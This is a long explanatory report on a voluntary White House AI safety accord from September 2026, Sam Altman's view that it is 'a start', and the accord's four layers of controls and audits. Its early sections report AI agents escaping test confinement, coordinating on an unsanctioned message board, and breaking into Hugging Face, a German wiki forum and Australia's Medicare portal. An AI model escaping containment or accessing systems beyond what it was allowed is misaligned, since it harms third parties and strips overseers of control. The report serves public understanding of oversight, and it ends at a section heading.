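# Sam Altman's view that the Trump AI accord is a start

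## How the accord came about

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six US technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pledge on AI safety. *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the accord "a good start" and said more would be needed over time. He was speaking in an interview that Vanity Fair recorded on 2 October and published on 5 October.

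OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord for the company; Altman did not sign. The other companies are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is run by Dario Amodei; Google, run by Sundar Pichai; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and is run by Mark Zuckerberg; xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of SpaceX; and Nvidia, run by Jensen Huang. Nvidia mainly sells the chips that others use to train and run AI. The other five, including OpenAI, compete to build the strongest models.

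### The basic terms

Developers train these models by running very large amounts of text, code and other data through a program and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, so nobody writes the models' behaviour line by line. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, giving them a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and letting them carry out many steps without a person approving each one.

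Alignment is how closely a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. Training shapes behaviour only indirectly, so a model can score well on every measure its developers chose and still do a task in a way they never wanted. Monitorability is how well people can see what a model is doing and why, and so catch misbehaviour. A company needs both. Without monitorability, it has little basis for believing that a model is aligned, however well the model has behaved so far.

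The accord is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise by companies that no statute requires and that sets no penalty of its own. Its text leaves room for later laws. Trump calls the wider arrangement, in which companies set and check their own safety rules, "self-policing".

### September 2026

The disclosures that put AI safety on the White House agenda began in July, when OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had escaped from a security test. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reported that the agent got out of the confinement that laboratories use to seal tests off from the internet, went online and attacked Hugging Face, a startup that hosts open-source models and datasets. At the end of August, The Irish Times, in *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (2026), reported that up to 700 agents had worked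 together through an unsanctioned message board. Alabama's attorney general called the episode an "AI lab leak".

On 7 September, Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported a second OpenAI case, which the company called a "misalignment", and accused the company of keeping quiet about it for weeks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*, noted that an OpenAI agent had also accessed Australia's Medicare portal, and Anthropic reported break-ins by its own agents. These were alignment failures in the plain sense that the developers had not wanted their systems inside other people's computers. The alleged delay bears more directly on self-policing, because a company that polices itself has a large say in when the public hears of its accidents.

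Company leaders were by then publicly asking for a slower pace, or at least for permission to consider one. Amodei had been among the most outspoken. Altman preferred the word "pacing", meaning deliberately limiting how fast models are trained or released. *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (ABC News, 2026) reported his call on 14 September and quoted him describing AI development as "walking a narrow middle path". A day later, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (Fortune, 2026) reported him saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model".

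Trump conceded little. In mid-September he insisted that he was not downplaying the risk, but he treated the gravest warnings as a hoax, and his administration preferred to let the industry write its own guidelines to keep the United States ahead of China. His most recent AI order, signed in June, only encouraged developers to give the government early access to new models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). By the end of September he was saying that the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News's *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, whose chamber would have to pass any federal statute, held much the same position, opposing both a pause and heavy regulation.

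A nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. The figures don't show whether people wanted a slowdown to come from statute, agreement among the companies or each company's own choice. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gave both figures and also described anger over the data centres that supply AI's computing power. Communities across the country were opposing them over electricity demand and utility bills. Republicans had reason to want a result they could show voters before the midterm elections on 3 November.

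Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop* on 24 September that Trump, Johnson and technology executives would meet on 29 September, and linked the meeting to growing pressure on Washington to regulate frontier AI companies. Amodei dined privately with Trump on Sunday 27 September.

### Who drafted the text

The best account of the accord's origin comes from two news outlets, both of which relied on unnamed sources. Semafor published the first report, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), the day after the signing. Gold traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson, who sat next to each other at the White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, in the week before the lunch. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles for the executives' meeting with Trump and circulated a draft beforehand. Huang helped win support among the guests.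 Gold cited one source familiar with the matter, and two others confirmed the story.

Later the same day, Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting who called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect, as Stan (2026) recounts in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Two of the five said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch, which is a somewhat larger role for Huang than rallying support. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

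The accounts of the seating at dinner, the circulation of the draft and Huang's role all come from anonymous sources. The two outlets agree on the outline, which is some evidence for it, but their sources may overlap, and people close to a deal often have reasons to want credit for it. Zuckerberg was more modest on the record. He told reporters outside the White House that the accord was "a start" and something the whole industry could come to, and did not mean it to be the last thing the companies would do.

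If the account is right, the text went from an idea raised at dinner to a presidential signature within days, and its main author runs one of the companies it covers. That doesn't make its promises bad, but it helps explain why the text is short and general, since rivals who disagreed about slowing down had to accept it at short notice.

### The lunch and the change of name

Thirty-one people confirmed they would attend the lunch on 29 September, according to a guest list Axios obtained. Besides the signatories, they included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir. Vice President JD Vance and several cabinet members attended for the administration. Brockman represented OpenAI because Altman was in San Francisco for DevDay, the company's annual conference. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord,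 although Nadella and Bezos attended the lunch.

Trump had begun the day by launching America.gov, an AI chatbot for government services, and promised at the launch never to "stifle" the technology. After lunch he led the executives out to the White House driveway and took questions for about half an hour while they stood behind him. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" and described the accord as "morally binding". Amodei was more guarded and told reporters that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

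Amodei and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, differed from the outset over how much the accord had settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei also called the pact "a start", while Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Three days later, Altman repeated, almost word for word, what two of the signatories had already said. Basu also noted that while Altman was on stage at DevDay, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' computers.

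On the same day, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He had tried out the name at the United Nations General Assembly a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and gives Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

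The order gives "super intelligence" the meaning that federal law already gives to artificial intelligence, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. This definition would include a spam filter. In AI research and in the industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, but the accord's title does not signal a special promise about such machines.

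The new name has caught on unevenly. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". By December federal officials were mostly complying, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms in use at the State Department and the Department of Energy, sometimes on the same page.

### From the signing to the interview

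Just after signing the accord, Trump discussed further measures in an interview with TIME. He said the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he threatened penalties for rogue AI agents (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The accord contains no penalties. Altman's comments to Vanity Fair appeared on 5 October alongside coverage of a separate interview with Politico, in which he argued that the world should accept some "bad things" from AI for the sake of its benefits, but not catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*).

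**Timeline, September to October 2026**

- **7 September:** TechRadar reports that an OpenAI agent hijacked a German wiki forum.
- **11 September:** Vanity Fair records its first interview with Altman.
- **14 September:** ABC News reports Altman's call for pacing; Trump insists that he is not downplaying the risk.
- **17–20 September:** Reuters and Ipsos conduct their poll on AI safety.
- **21–27 September:** Xi visits Washington. Zuckerberg and Johnson reportedly discuss the idea for the accord at the state dinner.
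- **24 September:** Axios reports that Trump will meet technology executives.
- **27 September:** Amodei dines with Trump.
- **28 September:** OpenAI halts the rollout of a new model.
- **29 September:** Trump hosts the lunch, signs the accord with the six company leaders and orders agencies to say "super intelligence".
- **30 September:** Semafor and Politico publish their accounts of the drafting.
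- **2 October:** Vanity Fair records its second interview with Altman, the one in which he discusses the accord.
- **5 October:** Vanity Fair publishes both interviews.

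## What the accord asks of the companies

Trump posted the accord on Truth Social late on 29 September. It has one page of text and one of signatures, so some reports call it a one-page pledge, while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counted two pages. The accord's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?*, gave the subtitle as "Frontier SI Responsibilities", with SI short for super intelligence. Kanchwala also noted that Trump's new term appears only in the title.

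The Indian news agency ANI described the accord part by part the next morning. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) carries the agency's report, which mixes quotation with paraphrase. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) carries the same report and quotes the accord's main promises directly.

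### Who signed

Trump signed the accord with six executives: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. OpenAI is the only one of the six companies whose chief executive did not sign. Brockman, its president, can make a public promise on its behalf, so Altman's absence doesn't change what OpenAI agreed to do. When Altman gave his opinion of the accord three days later, he was commenting on a promise that a colleague had signed.

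Leaders from Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch but did not sign. Both companies train their own models and rent out the computers that run other companies' models, so a hospital or bank that uses a signatory's model through either company has a promise only from the model's developer. Zuckerberg spoke of an accord for the whole industry, but ANI's account of the text includes no procedure for joining.

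Nvidia's position is also odd because the promises apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Nvidia mainly sells chips to such companies. ANI's account contains no definition of a frontier model either, so Nvidia can decide how much of the document applies to it. The other five companies can likewise decide whether it covers borderline cases, such as a smaller model that is weak in most respects but unusually good at finding security flaws.

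The accord begins with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and should earn the trust of customers and the public. This duty applies to each company separately, so Google makes no promise about Meta's models, and no company commits to reporting a rival that falls short. According to webindia123, the text also says companies must have robust processes for resolving issues promptly. The details are in what the accord calls "four layers of controls and audits".

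### The four layers

| Layer | Who acts | What they examine | Who receives their reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company's teams that run the controls | The models' capabilities and alignment, and whether the models get into systems they should not | The board committee |
| Internal team | Employees with the job of checking the controls | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and whether the company fixes problems | The board committee |
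| External auditor or evaluator | A person or firm outside the company | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | The board committee |
| Board committee | Directors of the company | The reports from everyone above, and whether the company fixes problems | Nobody named |

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. Finance staff run the daily controls, internal auditors test them, an outside accounting firm forms its own opinion, and a committee of directors hears from all of them. The reasoning is that people working to a deadline tend to overlook faults in their own work, so someone with less at stake should check it. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the signatories were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form, or had previously committed to them.

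**Internal controls.** Each company promises controls to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment". Monitoring capabilities means finding out what a model could do if asked, such as write software that breaks into a power company's computers. Monitoring alignment means finding out what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. A model can be dangerous in either respect, so testing for only one could miss a danger.

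The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. In cybersecurity, the worry is that a model will find and exploit flaws in other people's software, or help someone else do so. The main worry in biosecurity is that a model will help someone produce or spread a dangerous pathogen, and the chemical worry is the same for toxic agents. The accord's wording is "areas like" these, so the three are examples. The list omits nuclear weapons and mass manipulation of opinion, and a company could cover both or neither and still claim to have honored the accord.

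The accord has no thresholds. It doesn't define how much help with a pathogen is too much, or what a company must do once its tests show that a model has reached that point. The companies promise to monitor these dangers, but they decide how to respond to what they find.

The wording on break-ins goes further because it specifies a result. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and an outsider could in principle see that a company had failed to achieve this. Mascellino connected the clause to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into third parties' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar testing incidents.

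Even this promise leaves room for legal argument. Strictly, the companies promise to implement controls meant to prevent such access, so a company whose agent broke in somewhere could reply that its controls were robust and had failed once. "Unintended" is also ambiguous, because the text doesn't specify whose intention counts. If a criminal tells a model to break into a bank and it does, the user intended the access but the developer didn't. The developer's intention is the more natural reading, given the incidents that came before the accord, but one more sentence would have removed the ambiguity.

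Each company must "empower an internal team" to check that its controls and monitoring are "operating as intended" and to see that problems are fixed. The accord does not require this team to be separate from the people who build or sell the models. It also does not specify how senior the team must be, what records it may see, or what happens when a product manager disagrees with it.

Much depends on the word "empower". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* added detail to the New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings. According to company emails, executives had pressed for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If that account is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the problem but lacked the authority to make anyone act. A company could set up the team that the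 accord describes without giving it that authority.

The phrase "operating as intended", which recurs in the promise about external auditors, is a separate weakness because it means the controls are judged against the company's own intentions. Suppose a company sets an alarm to sound when an agent contacts more than a thousand outside computers in an hour, and an agent breaks into a hospital's computers after contacting ten. The alarm would stay silent, as its designers intended, and a checker could truthfully report that the control was working, because the fault lay in the choice of a thousand. Auditors in other fields treat a control's design and its operation as separate matters and can examine both. The accord's wording clearly covers operation, but it covers design only on a generous reading.

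The external audit is the only layer that involves someone from outside the company. Each company promises to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Under the accord, the outsider does not have to judge whether a model is safe to release, although an evaluator with enough access might form a view.

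Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, found this promise encouraging in an industry where companies have mostly assessed their own technology. But Desai argued that the accord leaves a critical gap because it does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour, and a customer would struggle to tell the difference.

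Desai described how this could happen. A developer hires a firm, they agree on a narrow scope, and the firm's tests produce a favourable report. If the firm also helped to design the controls, it has assessed its own work. If the largest risks fell outside the scope, customers may take a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. In another of Desai's cases, an evaluator finds a serious security flaw in a frontier model, and the developer disputes the finding or tries to narrow the assessment. Whether the finding stands depends on how freely the evaluator can report it. The verb "partner" adds to the concern about independence, since it suggests that the company chooses the evaluator and most likely pays it.

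Expertise is another difficulty. According to Desai, technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies a person to assess everything, but the accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company use only one kind. Desai pointed to a new joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC as a way to combine the two kinds of expertise. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

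Desai's article proposed that the signatories agree on minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work, with requirements that smaller developers could afford. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited assessors, which is a reason for caution about the remedy. The gap itself is easy to confirm, because the promise is one sentence long and leaves out the definitions.

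Six companies agreed in the accord to find someone to do something close to an outside inspection of their models. Trump, who had just signed the document, showed little enthusiasm for such inspection. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, adding that they were very complex.

Each company must designate an "independent committee of the board of directors". The committee oversees the work and receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors and evaluators. It must also ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. On paper, this is a real addition, because an external auditor can report to someone other than the managers whose controls the auditor is examining.

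The accord again does not define "independent." The term could mean directors who are not employees of the company, who have no financial ties to it, or whom its founder did not choose. At a company where one shareholder controls most of the votes, only the last definition would give the committee much distance from the person in charge, and it would be the hardest to meet. The committee also needs members who can understand technical reports, such as one on whether a model conceals its reasoning, but the accord does not require any director to have technical knowledge.

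No one oversees the committee. Reports from the engineers, the internal team and the external auditor go no further than its directors, whose legal duties are mainly to the company and its shareholders.

### Meetings and later laws

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. Four pages of detailed rules would soon have become outdated, so it makes sense to work out the details over time. But ANI's paraphrase gives no meeting frequency, chair or role for government officials or outside experts. It is also unclear whether the companies would vote on standards, or whether a standard would bind a company that voted against it. The companies could use these meetings to fill many of the gaps in the four layers, for instance by agreeing on what makes an auditor independent.

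The last part of the text concerns turning these voluntary practices into law. The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They used "may" rather than "should" and gave no date or legislature. "These steps" covers only the controls and audits, so a signatory could support a law requiring external audits and oppose one on licensing or liability without contradicting the accord.

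The next sentence is firmer. Whether or not a law requires it, the companies regard the controls and audits as critical to a safe future and are "committed to doing this". A company therefore cannot decently cite the lack of a law as its reason for doing nothing. Trump also signed the document. Rugaber and colleagues reported that, at the launch of America.gov that day, he had promised that the government would not support calls for "guardrails". The two positions are just about compatible, because agreeing that a law may make sense one day does not commit him to anything now.

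### What is missing

The accord includes no penalties, as Stan noted. Duball reported that nobody had announced a way to enforce the commitments, and Mascellino observed that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. According to Kanchwala, when a reporter asked why the rules were not tougher, Trump answered that the chief executives "love" America.

Existing law still applies to the companies. OpenAI faces a class action in a San Francisco court over the Hugging Face incident, under a California statute on computer access and fraud. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI. Duball pointed out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers and is therefore the agency most likely to look into a broken public promise.

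The accord also sets no date by which a company must hire an auditor or form a committee, and no interval at which it must repeat an assessment. The nearest thing to a time limit is the word "promptly" in the passage on resolving issues. Without a deadline, a company could go a long time without appointing an external auditor before anyone could say it had broken its promise.

ANI's account includes no duty to publish the audits, or even to announce that one has taken place. This fits poorly with the stated aim of the accord's four layers, which according to webindia123 is to reassure customers and the public, as well as the company itself, that the technology works as it should. Good reports will give the company grounds for confidence, but customers and the public will still have to take the company's word for it. A detailed account of a weak control would help an attacker, which is a fair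 argument against publishing everything. Companies could avoid that problem by publishing a summary, roughly as Desai asked, with the assessor's name, the scope, the main findings and the parts of the system that the assessor did not examine.

Nobody in the four layers has an explicit power to stop a release. The internal team and the board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, and one could argue that this includes withholding a dangerous model, though the text does not state this. A company could release a model with a known fault, work on the fault afterwards and describe this as remediation. In practice a board can overrule its managers, and managers can hold back a model themselves, as OpenAI did on the day before the signing. The accord does not require such a decision or specify what finding would trigger one. This omission, like the lack of published audits, is inferred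 from its absence in ANI's account of the text, whereas Stan and Desai separately reported the lack of penalties, deadlines and a definition of independence.

Trump suggested on the White House driveway that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". He also said that in the coming days, after consulting the industry, he would name someone to oversee the agreement. Kanchwala noted that it was unclear who would sit on the committee or whether its decisions would have any force. Neither the committee nor the overseer appears in ANI's account of the text, so the companies did not agree to answer to either.

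### The Medicare breach, layer by layer

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The accord did not exist in June, but we can work out what it would have required if OpenAI had already signed.

The first requirement is internal controls, and the breach is the kind of event they are meant to prevent. OpenAI did not want its agent inside the portal, so the access was "unintended" on the natural reading. The wording on break-ins, unlike the wording on monitoring, applies whether an agent is in training, under test or in ordinary use. Under the accord, OpenAI would have needed controls against such access and, once they failed, would have had to resolve the issue promptly.

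The internal team would then have had to find out why the controls let the agent through, or why the monitoring missed it, and make sure the company fixed them. This concerns OpenAI's own systems. The accord does not mention warning the owner of the portal, who might have a vulnerability to fix and records to check. "Remediated" could be stretched to include that warning, but security professionals usually treat telling the victim as a separate step.

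An external auditor might have been the first person outside OpenAI to learn of the breach, but that would have depended on the timing and scope of the audit. An assessment in May would have been too early, and the next could have been a year away. The promise is to assess whether controls work, which an auditor can do from a sample of records without seeing every incident. An auditor who did find the breach would have reported it to the board committee, but probably not to the Australian government, because firms that do this work normally sign confidentiality agreements.

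The board committee would have received the reports and had to make sure that OpenAI fixed the problems. It could have chosen to inform the Australian government in June, but the accord would not have required it to inform that government, the US government, the patients or the public. OpenAI could have used the regular meetings with other companies to warn Anthropic and Meta, whose models had got loose in similar ways, but sharing incidents is not among the stated purposes of those meetings.

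OpenAI could therefore have done everything in the accord after the breach and still not told the Australian government until September. Other rules, such as a data protection law or a contract, might have required it to speak sooner. The accord would have helped less directly, by informing more people, including directors and perhaps an outsider, any of whom might have insisted on telling the Australians. How much that helps depends on who those people are and how hard they are willing to push, and the accord lets the company choose them.

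## What Altman said, and what he left open

Altman gave his opinion of the accord in reply to one question, which Mark Guiducci of Vanity Fair asked on 2 October. Guiducci described the accord as an agreement for AI companies to regulate themselves, reminded Altman that he had said governments need to step up, and asked whether the accord falls short. As Stan reported, Altman called it "a good start" and "much better than nothing", and said he still believed that "we are going to need more over time".

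Altman then conceded that in some sense the accord "has no real power". But he thought that such agreements have social force and that people will point to this one, and he expected it to have some power between the companies. He did not say outright that the accord falls short, although anyone who thinks more is needed must think it does to some degree.

OpenAI had signed the accord three days earlier, so Altman, as its chief executive, was unlikely to call the accord worthless, and his praise is weak evidence of its quality. His admission that the accord lacks real power deserves more weight, because saying so did nothing to help OpenAI.

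Vanity Fair also disclosed an interest during the broadcast: its owner, Condé Nast, has a content deal with OpenAI. Such deals generally pay a publisher for the use of its articles in AI products. Guiducci's question was still pointed, and this exchange shows little sign that the deal softened it.

The day after the interviews appeared, Aronoff (2026) objected more broadly in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of the regulation of their companies. That is a fair complaint about much of the coverage of Altman. His view of the accord still matters because OpenAI is one of the companies any AI law would bind, and lawmakers will want to know what it would accept.

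### The interviews of 11 September and 2 October

Vanity Fair published two interviews with Altman on 5 October. Guiducci had recorded one of them on 11 September, 18 days before the signing, so nothing Altman said in it can be a comment on the accord. This is easy to miss because the interviews came out together and cover some of the same topics.

In September, Altman told Guiducci that there should be limits to the power of private companies and that the biggest decisions should reflect the will of the people. He also said that the companies would need antitrust exemptions to discuss slowing down together, and that the United States and China could agree on safety standards. The accord does little to limit private power in the sense Altman described, because it leaves each company to choose its own auditor and directors.

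Altman spoke to Fortune on the same day as the September recording. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the magazine's editor asked why he did not meet with Amodei, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to make a safety plan. "I think that will happen," Altman said, and declined to announce private discussions in advance. He had told OpenAI's staff earlier that week that the company might coordinate a pause with other laboratories, but that it was unclear whether all of them would agree, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Oreskovic.

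The accord may not be the pact Altman had in mind. Amodei, Musk and Google signed it, but it contains no promise to slow down. It also reportedly began with Zuckerberg, whom the Fortune question did not mention. If Altman had hoped for an agreement on pace, "a good start" would be a polite description of something smaller. This is conjecture, but it fits his other statements that month, most of which went further than the accord.

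### The "narrow middle path"

Altman set out his position most fully in a post on X late on 13 September. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, described the "narrow middle path" as running between two dangers. One is that humanity loses control of the future to AI. The other is that extraordinary power ends up in too few hands, with one person or company using a very powerful AI to press its worldview on everyone else.

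The path is narrow because a remedy for one danger can make the other worse. If a government allowed only one trusted laboratory to build the strongest models, control could fail in fewer places, but that laboratory would hold enormous power. If anyone could build them, power would be spread more widely, but the chance that somebody loses control would rise. The accord deals almost entirely with loss of control, through monitoring and the promise about break-ins, and includes nothing on the concentration of power.

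In the same post, Altman wrote that pacing AI development does not mean stopping it. He said progress would remain rapid, but companies should accept a slower pace than they could otherwise manage because safety work takes time and money. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

He also described a change in how OpenAI works. Earlier safety policies that AI companies wrote for themselves, such as Responsible Scaling Policies and Preparedness Frameworks, dealt mainly with the release of finished models. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, before any release, so a policy focused on release could miss that kind of harm. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases" before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to "significantly increase capability". A safety case, long used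 in industries such as nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score.

The practice Altman described is stricter than the accord because a company must make its safety case before a training run begins, and failing to make it is a reason not to start. Under the accord, a company monitors a model during training and deployment, and its staff report what they find. Altman told Fortune in mid-September that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it and that it follows human intentions. On CNBC on 29 September, the day of the signing, he spoke of "very confident safety cases", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. He was discussing OpenAI's own pacing,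 and Trump did not post the text of the accord until late that evening.

Altman said in the post that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. ABC News quoted him as "excited by ideas like independent auditors". The accord included independent auditors, at least in outline, but not consistent requirements, because each company decides for itself what its controls should catch.

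The day before that post, Altman had also backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, noted that Altman promised at the same time to give outside testers the same access as OpenAI's staff. The accord does not specify how much access an external auditor must have, so here too OpenAI had already promised more than it would sign on 29 September.

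### Standards and incident reports

On 21 September, eight days before the signing, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a mechanism for fitting together national and international standards for frontier models, with common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. It also argued that the United States should lead the work.

Altman took the proposal to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of infrastructure such as power grids. He said that the standards should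 not entrench the existing leaders, and that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

Incident reporting is the clearest example of something Altman had already asked for that the accord lacks. A rapid-reporting rule would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach soon after discovering it. When Guiducci asked whether the accord fell short, Altman could have cited incident reporting, which he had called for in a speech nine days earlier.

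### "Bad things" and catastrophic risks

Altman's views on acceptable risk help explain why he calls for more rules but resists many of them. In the Politico interview published on 5 October, he said society should accept "bounded risks" and risks it understands in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, but should not accept catastrophic risks. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Altman would reject severe limits on access even if they ended major hacks, scams and misuse, because he thought people would do far more good than harm with AI.

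He had been stricter about catastrophe at the United Nations, where he said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Nobody can meet that standard taken literally, since no evidence about a new model can reduce the estimated chance of disaster to zero. Altman also said in that speech that a company must make a strong case for human control before it trains a model, which is a more workable way to read the standard. He did not say how strong the case must be or who should judge it.

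The boundary between the two classes is also uncertain. The break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage, and in that respect it looks like one of the bad things that society might accept. But it was also a small loss of control, since nobody chose to misuse the agent and it acted against its developer's wishes. Altman's distinction gives little guidance on how regulators should treat a minor incident that is still evidence of a catastrophic risk.

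*Sam Altman专访* (2026), a digest of the Politico interview by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reported that Altman favoured limits and testing requirements for frontier models only. He opposed licences for models a generation or two behind, even if some bad things happened as a result. He supported third-party testing, but said that people must honour confidentiality agreements.

Altman presented this as a disagreement with Anthropic. He told Politico that some people think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules apply only to frontier models. If so, the two companies are closer on which models to regulate than Altman implied. They remain further apart on enforcement. Amodei has proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration,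 the US agency that certifies aircraft, with power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Altman has called for "consistent rules" and a "federal framework", which could include such a power or leave it out.

### The best case for "a good start"

Altman's short answer to Guiducci, that the accord was "much better than nothing", has a reasonable argument behind it. As of 29 September, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, the president had promised that morning not to support "guardrails", and the Speaker of the House opposed heavy regulation. A strict federal statute was not available, so the likely alternative to the accord was no common commitment.

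A weak text also has an advantage at this stage, because rivals will sign it. Meta and Anthropic have very different views on slowing down, and several companies would probably have refused to sign a promise to halt training at some threshold. Because five frontier developers and Nvidia have signed, later negotiators can start from an agreed list of controls and argue about how strict each one should be. This argument would be stronger if Microsoft and Amazon had signed too, but it still holds.

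The companies will also learn by doing the work, since nobody has long experience of auditing a frontier model. If five developers hire auditors and set up board committees, in a year or two there will be people who know which records an auditor needs and which tests are useful. Legislators could use that knowledge to write a better law than they could today. The accord's passage on codifying its steps allows for companies to act first and the law to follow.

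The promises might matter in the meantime through the social force Altman mentioned. Suppose Google appoints an auditor by January and another signatory has appointed none by June. Journalists can ask why, employees can raise it in staff meetings, and a hospital choosing between two models can make appointing an auditor a condition of the contract. Before the accord, the slower company could have replied that it had never agreed to an audit. The companies could also press each other, since each has a commercial reason to point out a rival's failure. But much of this depends on outsiders knowing who has kept the promises, and the accord does not require the companies to publish anything.

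The argument also depends on a first step making a second more likely. Lawmakers could instead become less likely to act if they conclude that the companies have dealt with the problem. Altman seemed aware that political attention was lagging, since he also told Vanity Fair that policy makers have not felt AI's exponential growth.

### Zuckerberg's "start" and Altman's

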